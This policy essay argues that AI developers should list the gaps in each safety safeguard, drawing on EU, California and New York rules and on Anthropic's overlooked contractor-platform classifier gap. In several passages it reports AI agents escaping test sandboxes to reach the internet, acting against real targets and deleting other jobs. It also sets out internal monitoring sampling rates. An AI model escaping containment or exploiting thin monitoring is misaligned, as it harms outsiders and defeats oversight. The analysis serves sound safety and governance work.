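The purpose of the rule also favours the broader reading. In the chapter's introduction, signatories accept that they must interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* reasons this way about a neighbouring clause, which requires companies to describe how they intend a model to behave, and argues that the clause exists to help the AI Office assess a company's safeguards. The same reasoning applies here, because the AI Office can hardly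 assess a classifier without knowing where it is switched off.

So the better reading is probably that "limitations" covers both gaps and weaknesses. That still leaves the question of how much detail is enough, because the chapter only requires detail in proportion to the risk. For the invented classifier, a minimal answer might be:

> The classifier may miss some harmful requests, and determined users may find ways around it.

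This describes limitations, but it would be true of almost any classifier. A full answer would include the earlier boundary statement, with its 12 laboratories and untested languages. It would also give the measured failure rates inside the boundary and any known side effects, such as how Fable 5.1's classifiers affect its resistance to prompt injection.

A company that gave the minimal answer could not be sure it had complied. The AI Office might consider the answer inadequate, or request the detailed description that the company has to keep anyway.

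Outsiders can't look up how companies have answered, because the full Model Reports go to the AI Office, not the public. Official guidance has so far dealt with other parts of the chapter. Besides the report on Commitment 8, the AI Office has published the results of a workshop on *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to help companies apply the code consistently, which would be a sensible place to settle what "limitations" means.

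Biological risk has received closer attention. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that the current requirements leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate these risks. Evaluations have largely focused on the standard public product and have covered programmes for trusted users less consistently. GovAI recommends evaluating those programmes too, and reporting how well safeguards perform against misuse. These steps would reveal weaknesses and cover one important way of accessing the model, but a company could take both and still overlook its contractor platforms.

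### Who signed, and how enforcement began

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the relevant one here. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show compliance in some other way.

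The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but enforcement was delayed for a year (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, the part of the AI Act on which the Safety and Security chapter is based. He found the AI Office very cooperative during the grace period but thinks it now expects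 companies to have their documents ready.

In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be a very blunt response to a vague paragraph about limitations, so a request for more information seems much more likely.

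Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that access to documents will be enough. Developers choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and she argues that nothing compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Deciding that a safeguard need not cover a particular threat is one such choice.

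Her criticism is a little too strong for companies that follow the code. They must describe how they decided to go ahead with a model, and they must keep records of "key decisions" about risk in case the AI Office requests them. But the AI Office has to know which decisions to ask about, which is hard when the Model Report never mentions an exclusion.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) is in force and applies to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a frontier safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to applying mitigations for catastrophic risks, reviewing before deployment whether the mitigations are adequate, and using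 third parties to assess how effective they are. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the other steps the company took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report. The developer must list the languages the model supports, but does not have to list the languages in which it has tested its safeguards.

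A contractor platform like Anthropic's might not require a transparency report. Under the statute, giving third parties access to a model primarily to develop or evaluate it does not count as "deploying" it, and contractors who give feedback on a model arguably have access for that purpose. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The statute doesn't define internal use, so it's unclear whether the term covers use by contractors.

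The most relevant part of SB 53 may be its ban on misleading statements. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The law sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

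A law that bans false statements but doesn't require companies to list gaps can encourage vagueness. If a company publishes a list of the platforms where its classifier is off, presents it as complete, and forgets one, it has made a false statement. If it had written only that it uses classifiers, the Attorney General would have to argue that the sentence was misleading by omission.

The good-faith exception reduces this problem. A company that carefully checked its surfaces but missed one could argue that its mistake was reasonable, which would be harder for a company that never looked. But the exception covers only statements, and a large developer can also be fined for failing to comply with its own framework. If the framework promises a classifier on every surface, overlooking one may breach it, even if the mistake was honest. A cautious lawyer would probably advise making few specific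 promises about coverage in the framework.

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers of a note such as "we have removed a list of surfaces without classifiers, for security reasons" would at least learn that the company has such a list.

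How detailed the frameworks should be is still an open question. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists it among the choices California faces as implementation begins. The report describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while enabling government bodies to verify their claims. It also finds that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Boundary statements would suit this approach, since a verifier could check a claim like "off at 12 laboratories" by counting. But SB 53 gives no agency general power to expand what companies must disclose, so requiring such statements might take a new law.

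### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the text in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's law almost word for word, including the ban on misleading statements, the good-faith exception and the grounds for redaction.

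New York requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" mitigations and the other listed topics, while California requires it only to describe how the company "approaches" them. A framework that only mentions the use of classifiers would be harder to defend in New York, but a long account of how the classifiers work could still count as "in detail" even if it omitted where they are off.

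New York also lets a new office within its Department of Financial Services make rules to implement the law. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines they would help safety and transparency. It could therefore try to require a statement of what each safeguard leaves uncovered, without new legislation.

| | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
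|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet duties enforceable since August 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| What companies must write about safeguards | All safety mitigations, how they meet the standard, and "their limitations" | How the company approaches mitigations | In detail, how the company handles mitigations |
| Conditions that would undermine the safety argument | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
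| What companies may withhold | From the AI Office, only what national security laws require; from the public, much more | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material, with an explanation | The same as in California |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaches of the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Companies can use one document to satisfy several of these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the European code. A template framework from METR (2025) combines the two sets of requirements and marks which set each passage comes from. Using one document saves work and makes companies easier to compare. But neither set requires the public document to list a safeguard's gaps, so a company that aims only for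 the legal minimum has no reason to include them.

### Federal access before release

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. What developers have to tell officials about their safeguards isn't public, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Early access would let officials test the version of the model they receive, but they would have to ask the company where else it runs the model and which safeguards are switched off there.

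## Why list gaps for each safeguard and not only for the whole system

None of these laws and codes settles whether companies ought to list the gaps in each safeguard. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. A statement about the whole system can hide gaps that matter.
2. Developers can identify many of the gaps in their safeguards.
3. Outside reviewers can use a list of those gaps.
4. Developers can keep the harm from disclosing the gaps below the benefit.

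If all four premises are true, developers should write a boundary statement for each safeguard and show it to at least some outsiders. If the first is false, the others hardly matter, because an estimate of the overall remaining risk would be enough. This section tests the first premise, and the next three test the others in order.

### The case for judging only the whole system

Harm comes from whatever gets past all of a company's safeguards, so a gap that another safeguard fills may not matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares defence in depth to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together can greatly reduce infections although none is fully effective. Even an accurate list of everything a mask doesn't stop would be a poor guide to a person's chance of falling ill.

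Lists of gaps could also mislead people. The entry "off for 12 laboratories" sounds alarming to a reader who forgets that the company vets the laboratories. A manager might drop the safeguard with the longest list, even if it was the most useful one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety measures for AI agents, asks readers to treat the limitations of one layer of protection as a reason to add protection elsewhere, not to drop the layer. Writing the lists also takes effort, probably from people who could be closing the gaps. On this view, a company should instead test its complete system by attacking it, estimate the risk that remains, and publish the estimate.

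Designers who want one safeguard to cover for another have to know what the first leaves uncovered, so they need a list of each safeguard's gaps even if nobody else does. Without that list, the estimate for the whole system can also be badly wrong. The combined system still needs testing, since only that would have revealed that Fable 5.1's classifiers can weaken its resistance to prompt injection.

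### What a single figure can hide

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth. It gives the basic formula. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability m_i, and the layers fail independently, an attack gets past all n of them with probability

m_1 × m_2 × … × m_n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company relies on refusal training and a classifier, and that each misses 5% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

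Now suppose that both are off on the same 2% of traffic, perhaps because an internal tool runs a "helpful-only" model without the classifier. If harmful requests are spread evenly over the traffic, the chance that a random one gets through is

(0.98 × 0.0025) + (0.02 × 1) = 0.02245

or about 2.2%, nine times as high as before. The result would be very different if each layer were off on a different 2%.

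| Where the layers are off | Each layer's own miss rate | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5% | 0.25% |
| Each on a different 2% of traffic | 6.9% | 0.44% |
| Both on the same 2% of traffic | 6.9% | 2.2% |

Each of the two layers misses 6.9% overall, whether or not their gaps coincide. Multiplying those figures gives a combined miss rate of 0.48%, which is nearly right if the gaps are in different places but far too low if they coincide. To find out which is true, the company has to know where each layer is off.

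The company also can't tell from the combined figure what to fix. If engineers improved the classifier so that it missed only 1% of harmful requests where it runs, the combined rate would fall from 2.2% to 2.0%. If they left the classifier as it was and switched it on for the 2% of traffic where it doesn't run, the rate would fall to about 0.35%.

All of these rates are for a random harmful request, but attackers don't choose their routes at random. On the protected routes, someone who makes 100 independent tries has about a 22% chance of getting at least one answer. An attacker who can use the internal tool meets no safeguard and gets an answer on the first try, whether the tool carries 2% of the traffic or 0.02%. But most attackers can't log in to an internal tool, so the real risk depends on how many can. The uplift model can include that number if the developer splits attempts by surface.

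### When layers fail for the same reason

Layers that run on every surface can still fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If whatever defeats one defeats them all, that chance is 10%, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

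Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Reliability engineers describe them with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also makes the other components fail. In the invented example, if a tenth of each layer's 5% miss rate came from a common cause, the combined miss rate would be 0.005 + 0.045² = 0.7%, almost three times the rate for independent layers.

Dung and Mai looked for common causes of failure by checking seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies train models today: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. These three share almost all of their failure conditions, so combining them adds less safety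 than it seems to.

AI debate and representation engineering make a much better pair. In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and adjust the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Of the seven conditions, only dangerous generalisation from safety training clearly defeats both techniques. Dung and Mai could see this because they had listed each technique's failure conditions separately. They also argue that research should often favour a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the rest.

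Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that work during deployment, and most of the conditions are closer to weaknesses than to gaps in coverage. It is better support for listing each technique's limits than for any particular claim about the classifiers on today's products.

Few studies have measured safeguards like those used in deployed systems. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a paper on layered checks for AI agents, describes the closest earlier attempt. That attempt tested seven layers of defence against jailbreaks, including filters, a classifier and probes of the model's internal activity, all protecting one openly released model from one adaptive attacker. The researchers found that a different pair of layers stood out when they labelled the results differently, and concluded that they could not determine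 why from their data.

Software provides better evidence. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently and found that they don't. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of their experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 programs from the original specification. Many of the failures were shared. The paper also cites findings that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. Many safeguards are AI models, so a classifier built from the same family as the model it guards may well miss the requests that the model fails to refuse.

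*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the first International AI Safety Report, concludes that layering safeguards strengthens overall protection. It also cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer got through several layers. At that time, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could bypass safeguards about half the time. It adds that safeguards vary in effectiveness between deployment contexts and that developers often apply them inconsistently.

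The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines defence in depth as layers of independent safeguards, so a company that uses the term is claiming both that it has several layers and that they fail independently. The report also finds that developers differ widely in how much they share about their safeguards. Without details about a developer's safeguards, outsiders can't judge whether the layers are independent.

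### Setting safeguards against threats

Engineers already use Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to study a system part by part, recording how each part can fail, why, and with what effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the standard techniques that developers could draw on.

A company could make a similar table from its boundary statements. This one is for the company with the invented biology classifier, and adds more invented details. "Yes" means the safeguard is running on that surface and the company intends it to work against that threat there.

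| Threat and surface | Refusal training | Biology classifier | Log monitoring | Customer vetting | Weight protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An amateur asks about a listed pathogen in the public app | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An employee asks about a listed pathogen on an internal tool | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| A thief with a vetted laboratory's password asks about a listed pathogen | Yes | No | No | No | No |
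| An amateur asks the public app to help design a new pathogen | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A state steals the weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| An AI agent reaches the internet from a test environment | No | No | No | No | No |

The classifier and the monitoring are both off for the vetted laboratories. The person responsible for each could defend the exclusion by pointing to the vetting. But the vetting only checks the laboratory, so it doesn't stop a thief who has the laboratory's password. That leaves only the model's refusals to stop the thief, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

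The company already knew that nothing in the table covers a state that steals the weights, but it may not have noticed that nothing covers the escaping agent either. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped, reaching the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacking into companies. The invented company may have a sandbox that would stop this but have left it out of the table. If so, someone should add a column for it and check that it works.

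A red-team test of the public app would give information about only two of the six rows.

Expert opinion also suggests that a safeguard's value depends on the threat. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. Between 51% and 84% agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would help, depending on the risk. The survey assumed that companies would carry out the measures well, so its results don't cover surfaces where a filter is off.

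### What such a table leaves out

The table describes each safeguard in isolation, so it would not show an interaction like the one between Fable 5.1's classifiers and its resistance to prompt injection. Ziosi and colleagues find that existing techniques for identifying risks generally handle complex interactions poorly. A company therefore still has to test its safeguards together.

A "Yes" can also describe a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts, one that stops 60%, or one that, like monitoring, mainly detects them. Percentages in the cells might look more exact than they are, because many safeguards are too new to have a track record, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on how well safeguards for frontier AI work as severely limited.

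Even experts can lose a caveat when they reduce a judgement to a mark in a table. Dung and Mai mark one technique, in which people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker models, as safe from models that pretend to be aligned, but they say in their text that such deception could affect it.

The most serious problem is a missing row. Before 2026, Anthropic's table would have had no row for its contractor platforms. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that lists of risks can give a misleading sense of completeness. They also find that many companies' safety frameworks focus on what models can do and tend to do, and pay less systematic attention to the context of deployment. If so, a table is more likely to leave out a surface than a danger in the model.

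### How far the first premise holds

A company could avoid the mistake in the arithmetic without publishing anything about individual safeguards, by estimating the remaining risk separately for each threat on each surface. Those estimates would reveal the unprotected 2% of traffic. The first premise is therefore clearly true of a single overall figure or a test on the public product, but less clearly true of a whole-system estimate broken down by threat and surface.

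Even so, the company can't produce that breakdown without finding out which safeguards run where, which is most of the work of writing the boundary statements. The breakdown also wouldn't show what each route depends on. In the invented table, refusal training is the only protection against the thief with the laboratory's password and against amateurs who want to design a new pathogen. If the company relaxed that training because customers complained that the model refused too many biology questions, test results for listed pathogens in the public app might barely change, because the classifier would still block most of the requests. But the two threats that only refusal training protects against would become much more dangerous, and someone with the list of each safeguard's gaps would know to check them first.

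There is good enough reason to list each safeguard's gaps alongside an overall estimate of risk, which the lists can't replace. The lists matter most where an attacker can choose an unprotected route, where two safeguards are off in the same place, or where the system relies on a single safeguard. If several strong safeguards cover a gap, one line naming them is probably enough.

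## Can developers know their own gaps?

The second premise is that developers can identify many of the gaps in their safeguards, which depends on how well they search. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best public test of this so far, because it describes a large gap that the company overlooked for eleven months.

### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

Anthropic's contractor platforms had a safeguard gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when their biology classifiers were off. According to The Next Web, the vast majority of the roughly 50,000 contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model, so they could have asked it about anything.

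The setting that let requests through also turned off the record of flags, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Reviewers could have found the flagged requests if the classifiers had still recorded their flags. Without that record, the platforms would have looked to a reviewer like platforms where nobody ever asked about weapons.

For the later search of the transcripts, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for harmful biological content in every message a person sent in the affected period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations covered material with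 both good and bad uses.

This is fairly reassuring, but the search had limits. If Sonnet 5 missed a harmful message, no person saw it. The sample of red-teaming transcripts was also small. If ten of the 378 were real misuse, a random sample of 30 would contain none of them about 43% of the time. Setting this group aside assumes that everyone hired for red-teaming was honest, and Anthropic doubts that many of its vendors could have screened out a malicious applicant.

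Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning fits its threat model of a novice who needs many answers, but short conversations would be weaker evidence of low risk from an expert who needed only a few.

### Why the February report missed the platforms

Anthropic presented its February 2026 report as an assessment of the company's activities as a whole, including models it ran only internally. The appendices list all Claude models by release date. The contents page shows no equivalent list of surfaces, though one appendix is redacted. Checking the list of models would not have exposed the gap, because the models on the contractor platforms were presumably listed.

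The February report covered users who were exempt from the classifiers and listed manual vetting as the safeguard for them. The contractors had the same exemption in practice, though apparently no one at Anthropic had decided to grant it.

Many people at Anthropic must have known about the platforms, since somebody signed the contracts with the vendors, paid them, and used the feedback. But Anthropic later acknowledged that the people assessing biological risk had not considered the platforms as a risk surface. A required list of surfaces might have helped, because whoever wrote it would have had to ask other teams where people could use the models. A list written from memory would probably have left the platforms out again.

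### Two revised ratings

Press accounts of the August report can seem to conflict because Anthropic raised two ratings from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) covers only the rating for AI systems that tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. The Next Web covers both changes but concentrates on the rating for biological and chemical weapons.

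| Threat | Rating in the February report | Revised rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low, as of August | Incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| Production of known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, applied back to February | The contractor platforms |

SC Media adds to the confusion by calling the tampering threat "Threat Model 2". In the contents list of its August report, Anthropic labels misalignment as the first of its autonomy threat models. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (*Anthropic Risk Report*), the revision of the February weapons rating is in section 4.6.1. Section 4 covers chemical and biological weapons, so the revision does not concern misalignment.

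The two changes had different reasons. The safeguards against weapons had been weaker in February than Anthropic believed, so its risk estimate had been too low. On misalignment, it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it had become less certain. Neither label has a number attached, so readers can't tell how much either estimate moved.

### What one overlooked gap suggests about others

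Anthropic concluded from the contractor gap that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An example with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a company's routine checks are either good, with a 20% chance each month of finding a gap like this one, or poor, with a 5% chance. Good checks would miss such a gap for eleven months about 9% of the time, and poor checks about 57% of the time. If good and poor checks seemed equally likely at first, discovering an eleven-month gap would raise the probability that the checks are poor to about 87%, and poor checks would probably have missed other gaps too.

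Anthropic did have other gaps. The Next Web, thezvi and Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, describe how several of them came to light:

| Gap | What brought it to light |
|---|---|
| A few contractors could use models outside their assigned work for several weeks. | A tip from outside the company |
| Test environments that staff believed were sealed had internet access. | A review that Anthropic began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
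| AI agents ran without monitoring on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. | One of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs |
| Filters failed to keep certain transcripts out of the training data for several generations of models. | An investigation into a recent model's behaviour |

Routine checks that safeguards were running found none of these gaps. The table is a biased sample, since a gap that someone fixes within a day is unlikely to appear in a risk report. Still, it suggests that Anthropic often learned about its gaps from their consequences or from other people.

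Without records, a company may also be unable to tell what an unmonitored agent was trying to do. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because nothing recorded what the agent was doing. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of clusters like that one.

### Test environments as surfaces

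Developers can easily leave test environments off a list of surfaces because customers never use them. Developers also turn safeguards off in these environments to find out what the model can do without them.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times using several models, with internet access on and the models' cyber safeguards off. ai.rud.is reports that in ten of the runs, or about 8%, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The institute says no harm resulted.

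The contractor gap involved a forgotten setting, but here the institute knew that the safeguards were off and the internet was on. Each choice has a sensible purpose in a test, but together they left little except the model's own judgement to protect outsiders. An honest boundary statement for the cybersecurity classifier would have listed it as "off" for this surface, with very little to put under "Safeguard relied on instead". Writing that entry before the test might have led someone to restrict the internet access or watch the runs live.

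Anthropic and an outside partner mistakenly thought that Anthropic's own test environments had no internet access, and the models' instructions included this claim. A list of surfaces would have included these environments but described them wrongly. Someone had to test the connection to find the error, because the people in charge would have given the same wrong answer.

After these incidents, Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The requirements should at least give the company a record of which partners run models this way.

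### Gaps that need no search

A company knows about some gaps because it created them. Checking every internal use of a model is expensive, so Anthropic's monitoring after the fact covers only a sample of some kinds of traffic. ai.rud.is gives these rates from the August report:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Answers only | All |
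| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Answers only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful actions from common coding agents | Requests and answers | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Requests and answers | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Requests and answers | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If each request has an independent 0.2% chance of being checked, an incident of 100 requests has about an 18% chance of being checked at least once, and an incident of 1,000 requests has about an 86% chance. Monitoring at this rate will therefore probably miss short incidents, and Anthropic can decide whether another safeguard has to cover them.

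Anthropic didn't need to investigate to learn the sampling rates, because its own staff chose them. Developers can just as easily know which threats they exclude by design, which languages are missing from a test set, and which customers have approved exemptions. The second premise is well supported in all these cases.

### Finding a surface that nobody listed

Surfaces like the contractor platforms are harder to find. A sensible first step is to build the list from records kept for other reasons, such as contracts, invoices, user accounts and the keys that let software call a model. Fifty thousand contractors generate many such records. By checking what each payment and key was for, the person compiling the list could find the contractor platforms without having thought of them as a risk.

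The next step is to compare the list with what the servers actually did. Each server that runs a model can count the requests it answers, and the classifier can count the requests it checks, including the harmless ones. Here are some invented figures for one month at the company with the invented biology classifier:

| Surface | Requests answered | Requests the classifier checked |
|---|---|---|
| Public app | 600 million | 600 million |
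| API | 380 million | 377 million |
| Internal tools | 8 million | 0 |
| Not on the list | 12 million | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 million | 977 million |

The 12 vetted laboratories account for the 3 million unchecked API requests, and the internal tools have an approved exemption. The other 12 million are unexplained. The company found them only because it took the total from its servers. If it had instead added up the traffic on the surfaces it knew about, it would have got 988 million and seen nothing wrong.

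Twelve million is also roughly the monthly average on Anthropic's contractor platforms (133 million exchanges over eleven months). A comparison like this might have exposed the gap within weeks. It would not help with stolen weights or a server missing from the company's records, because the company would have no counts from either.

Counting checks is better than counting flags, since a surface with no flags might have honest users. But an absence of flags can also be a warning. Red-teamers on the contractor platforms were asking for harmful biological material, and Sonnet 5 later rated hundreds of their transcripts as high risk, so working classifiers would almost certainly have flagged some of them. The company could also test every listed surface each day by sending a harmless message that the classifier always flags and confirming that the flag reaches a reviewer.

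Some surfaces come to light only when staff search old transcripts for signs of a problem. Anthropic's search for tests with unintended internet access shows how much the starting point matters. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. (In thezvi's account, the models had internet access in all 141,006 of these runs, which is more than Anthropic says.)

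The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, then asked whether Anthropic could confirm that these three incidents were the only ones. The AI agent that searched the transcripts for the scan had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed this set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and in it they found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

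Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. These included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, as well as training environments and the logs of agents started by other agents. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

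The first search began with the places where staff suspected a problem, so it could miss problems elsewhere. The second looked for traces of the problem almost everywhere. A company could look for missing classifiers in the same way, by searching all its traffic for requests with no classifier decision attached. Even the second search could find only incidents that Anthropic had stored and Claude recognised.

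Anthropic's longer-term plan, which thezvi quotes from the August report, is to reach an "eyes on everything" state. The company would collect logs of all critical AI development activities in one place and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles. This could reveal many unlisted surfaces, but it would have revealed the contractor platforms only if somebody had counted them as "critical". The stated aims also don't specifically include checking that each safeguard is running, which would be easy to add.

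AI could also help check the list. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the company's draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The review took 24 minutes and produced criticisms that Anthropic called fair. As Mythos 5 pointed out, a model reviewing an assessment of its own risks has a conflict of interest. The conflict would matter less if Anthropic asked it to find every program in the codebase that calls a model, because staff could check each answer. Someone with only the finished report can't make that search, and METR's staff had only the report when they wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

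Developers can also find gaps by learning from other companies' mistakes. OpenAI's incident led Anthropic to find its own unsealed test environments, and Slabe notes that Meta made a similar disclosure in August. Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will look for the same ones. The Next Web reported that, as of mid-August, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. They may have checked and found nothing, but it would be useful to know whether they checked.

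### What a developer can honestly claim

These methods would find many gaps, but none of them can show that a list is complete. The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report explicitly claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient". Mowshowitz rejects this claim. He finds the report's eight routes to harm useful, but doubts that addressing them would protect the company against something unexpected. Stating the claim at least lets him dispute it. A biology chapter could similarly claim that the company has identified every surface, and give the evidence.

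The second premise is therefore true as worded, since it says "many" gaps and not all of them. It would be a mistake to reject boundary statements because some gaps will be missing, but also a mistake to accept one without knowing how the company looked. The invented boundary statement from earlier has a date but no account of the search behind it. It needs one more row:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
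| How we checked | On 1 December 2026 we compared the servers' count of requests for November with the classifier's count. We could not match 12 million requests to any surface in this statement. We are tracing them and will publish the result by 15 December. |

With that row in place, the company would have to change its claim that the classifier "runs on every other surface" to "runs on every other surface the company has found".

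## What stated gaps allow outside reviewers to check

The third premise is that outside reviewers can use a list of a safeguard's gaps. How much the list helps depends on what access they have and what they want to find out. Some are government testers with access to unreleased models, while others have only the published PDF. The table separates four tasks.

| Task | What a boundary statement contributes | What the reviewer still needs |
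|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the safeguard runs where the developer says | A list of surfaces to check | An account on each surface, or the server settings and logs |
| Test how strong it is there | The threats and conditions that make a fair test | Versions of the model with and without the safeguard, and plenty of time |
| Judge whether the excluded threats matter | The exclusions and the reasons for them | Knowledge of the threat, and sometimes unpublished test results |
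| Judge whether the list is complete | A claim that a missing surface would contradict | Records that the developer keeps for other purposes, and staff to interview |

### Confirming that a safeguard runs

On a public app, anyone can check whether a classifier is on by sending a harmless message that it is supposed to block. On an internal tool or a contractor platform, a reviewer needs the company to provide an account or show the settings.

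A reviewer who checks only a sample of platforms can easily miss the ones where a safeguard is off. Suppose a company claims its classifier runs on 40 platforms, but it is off on two of them. A reviewer who tests ten platforms at random has about a 44% chance of including at least one of the two. Testing 20 raises the chance to about 76%. The company's own daily test results could cover all 40, but then the reviewer has to check that those results are genuine.

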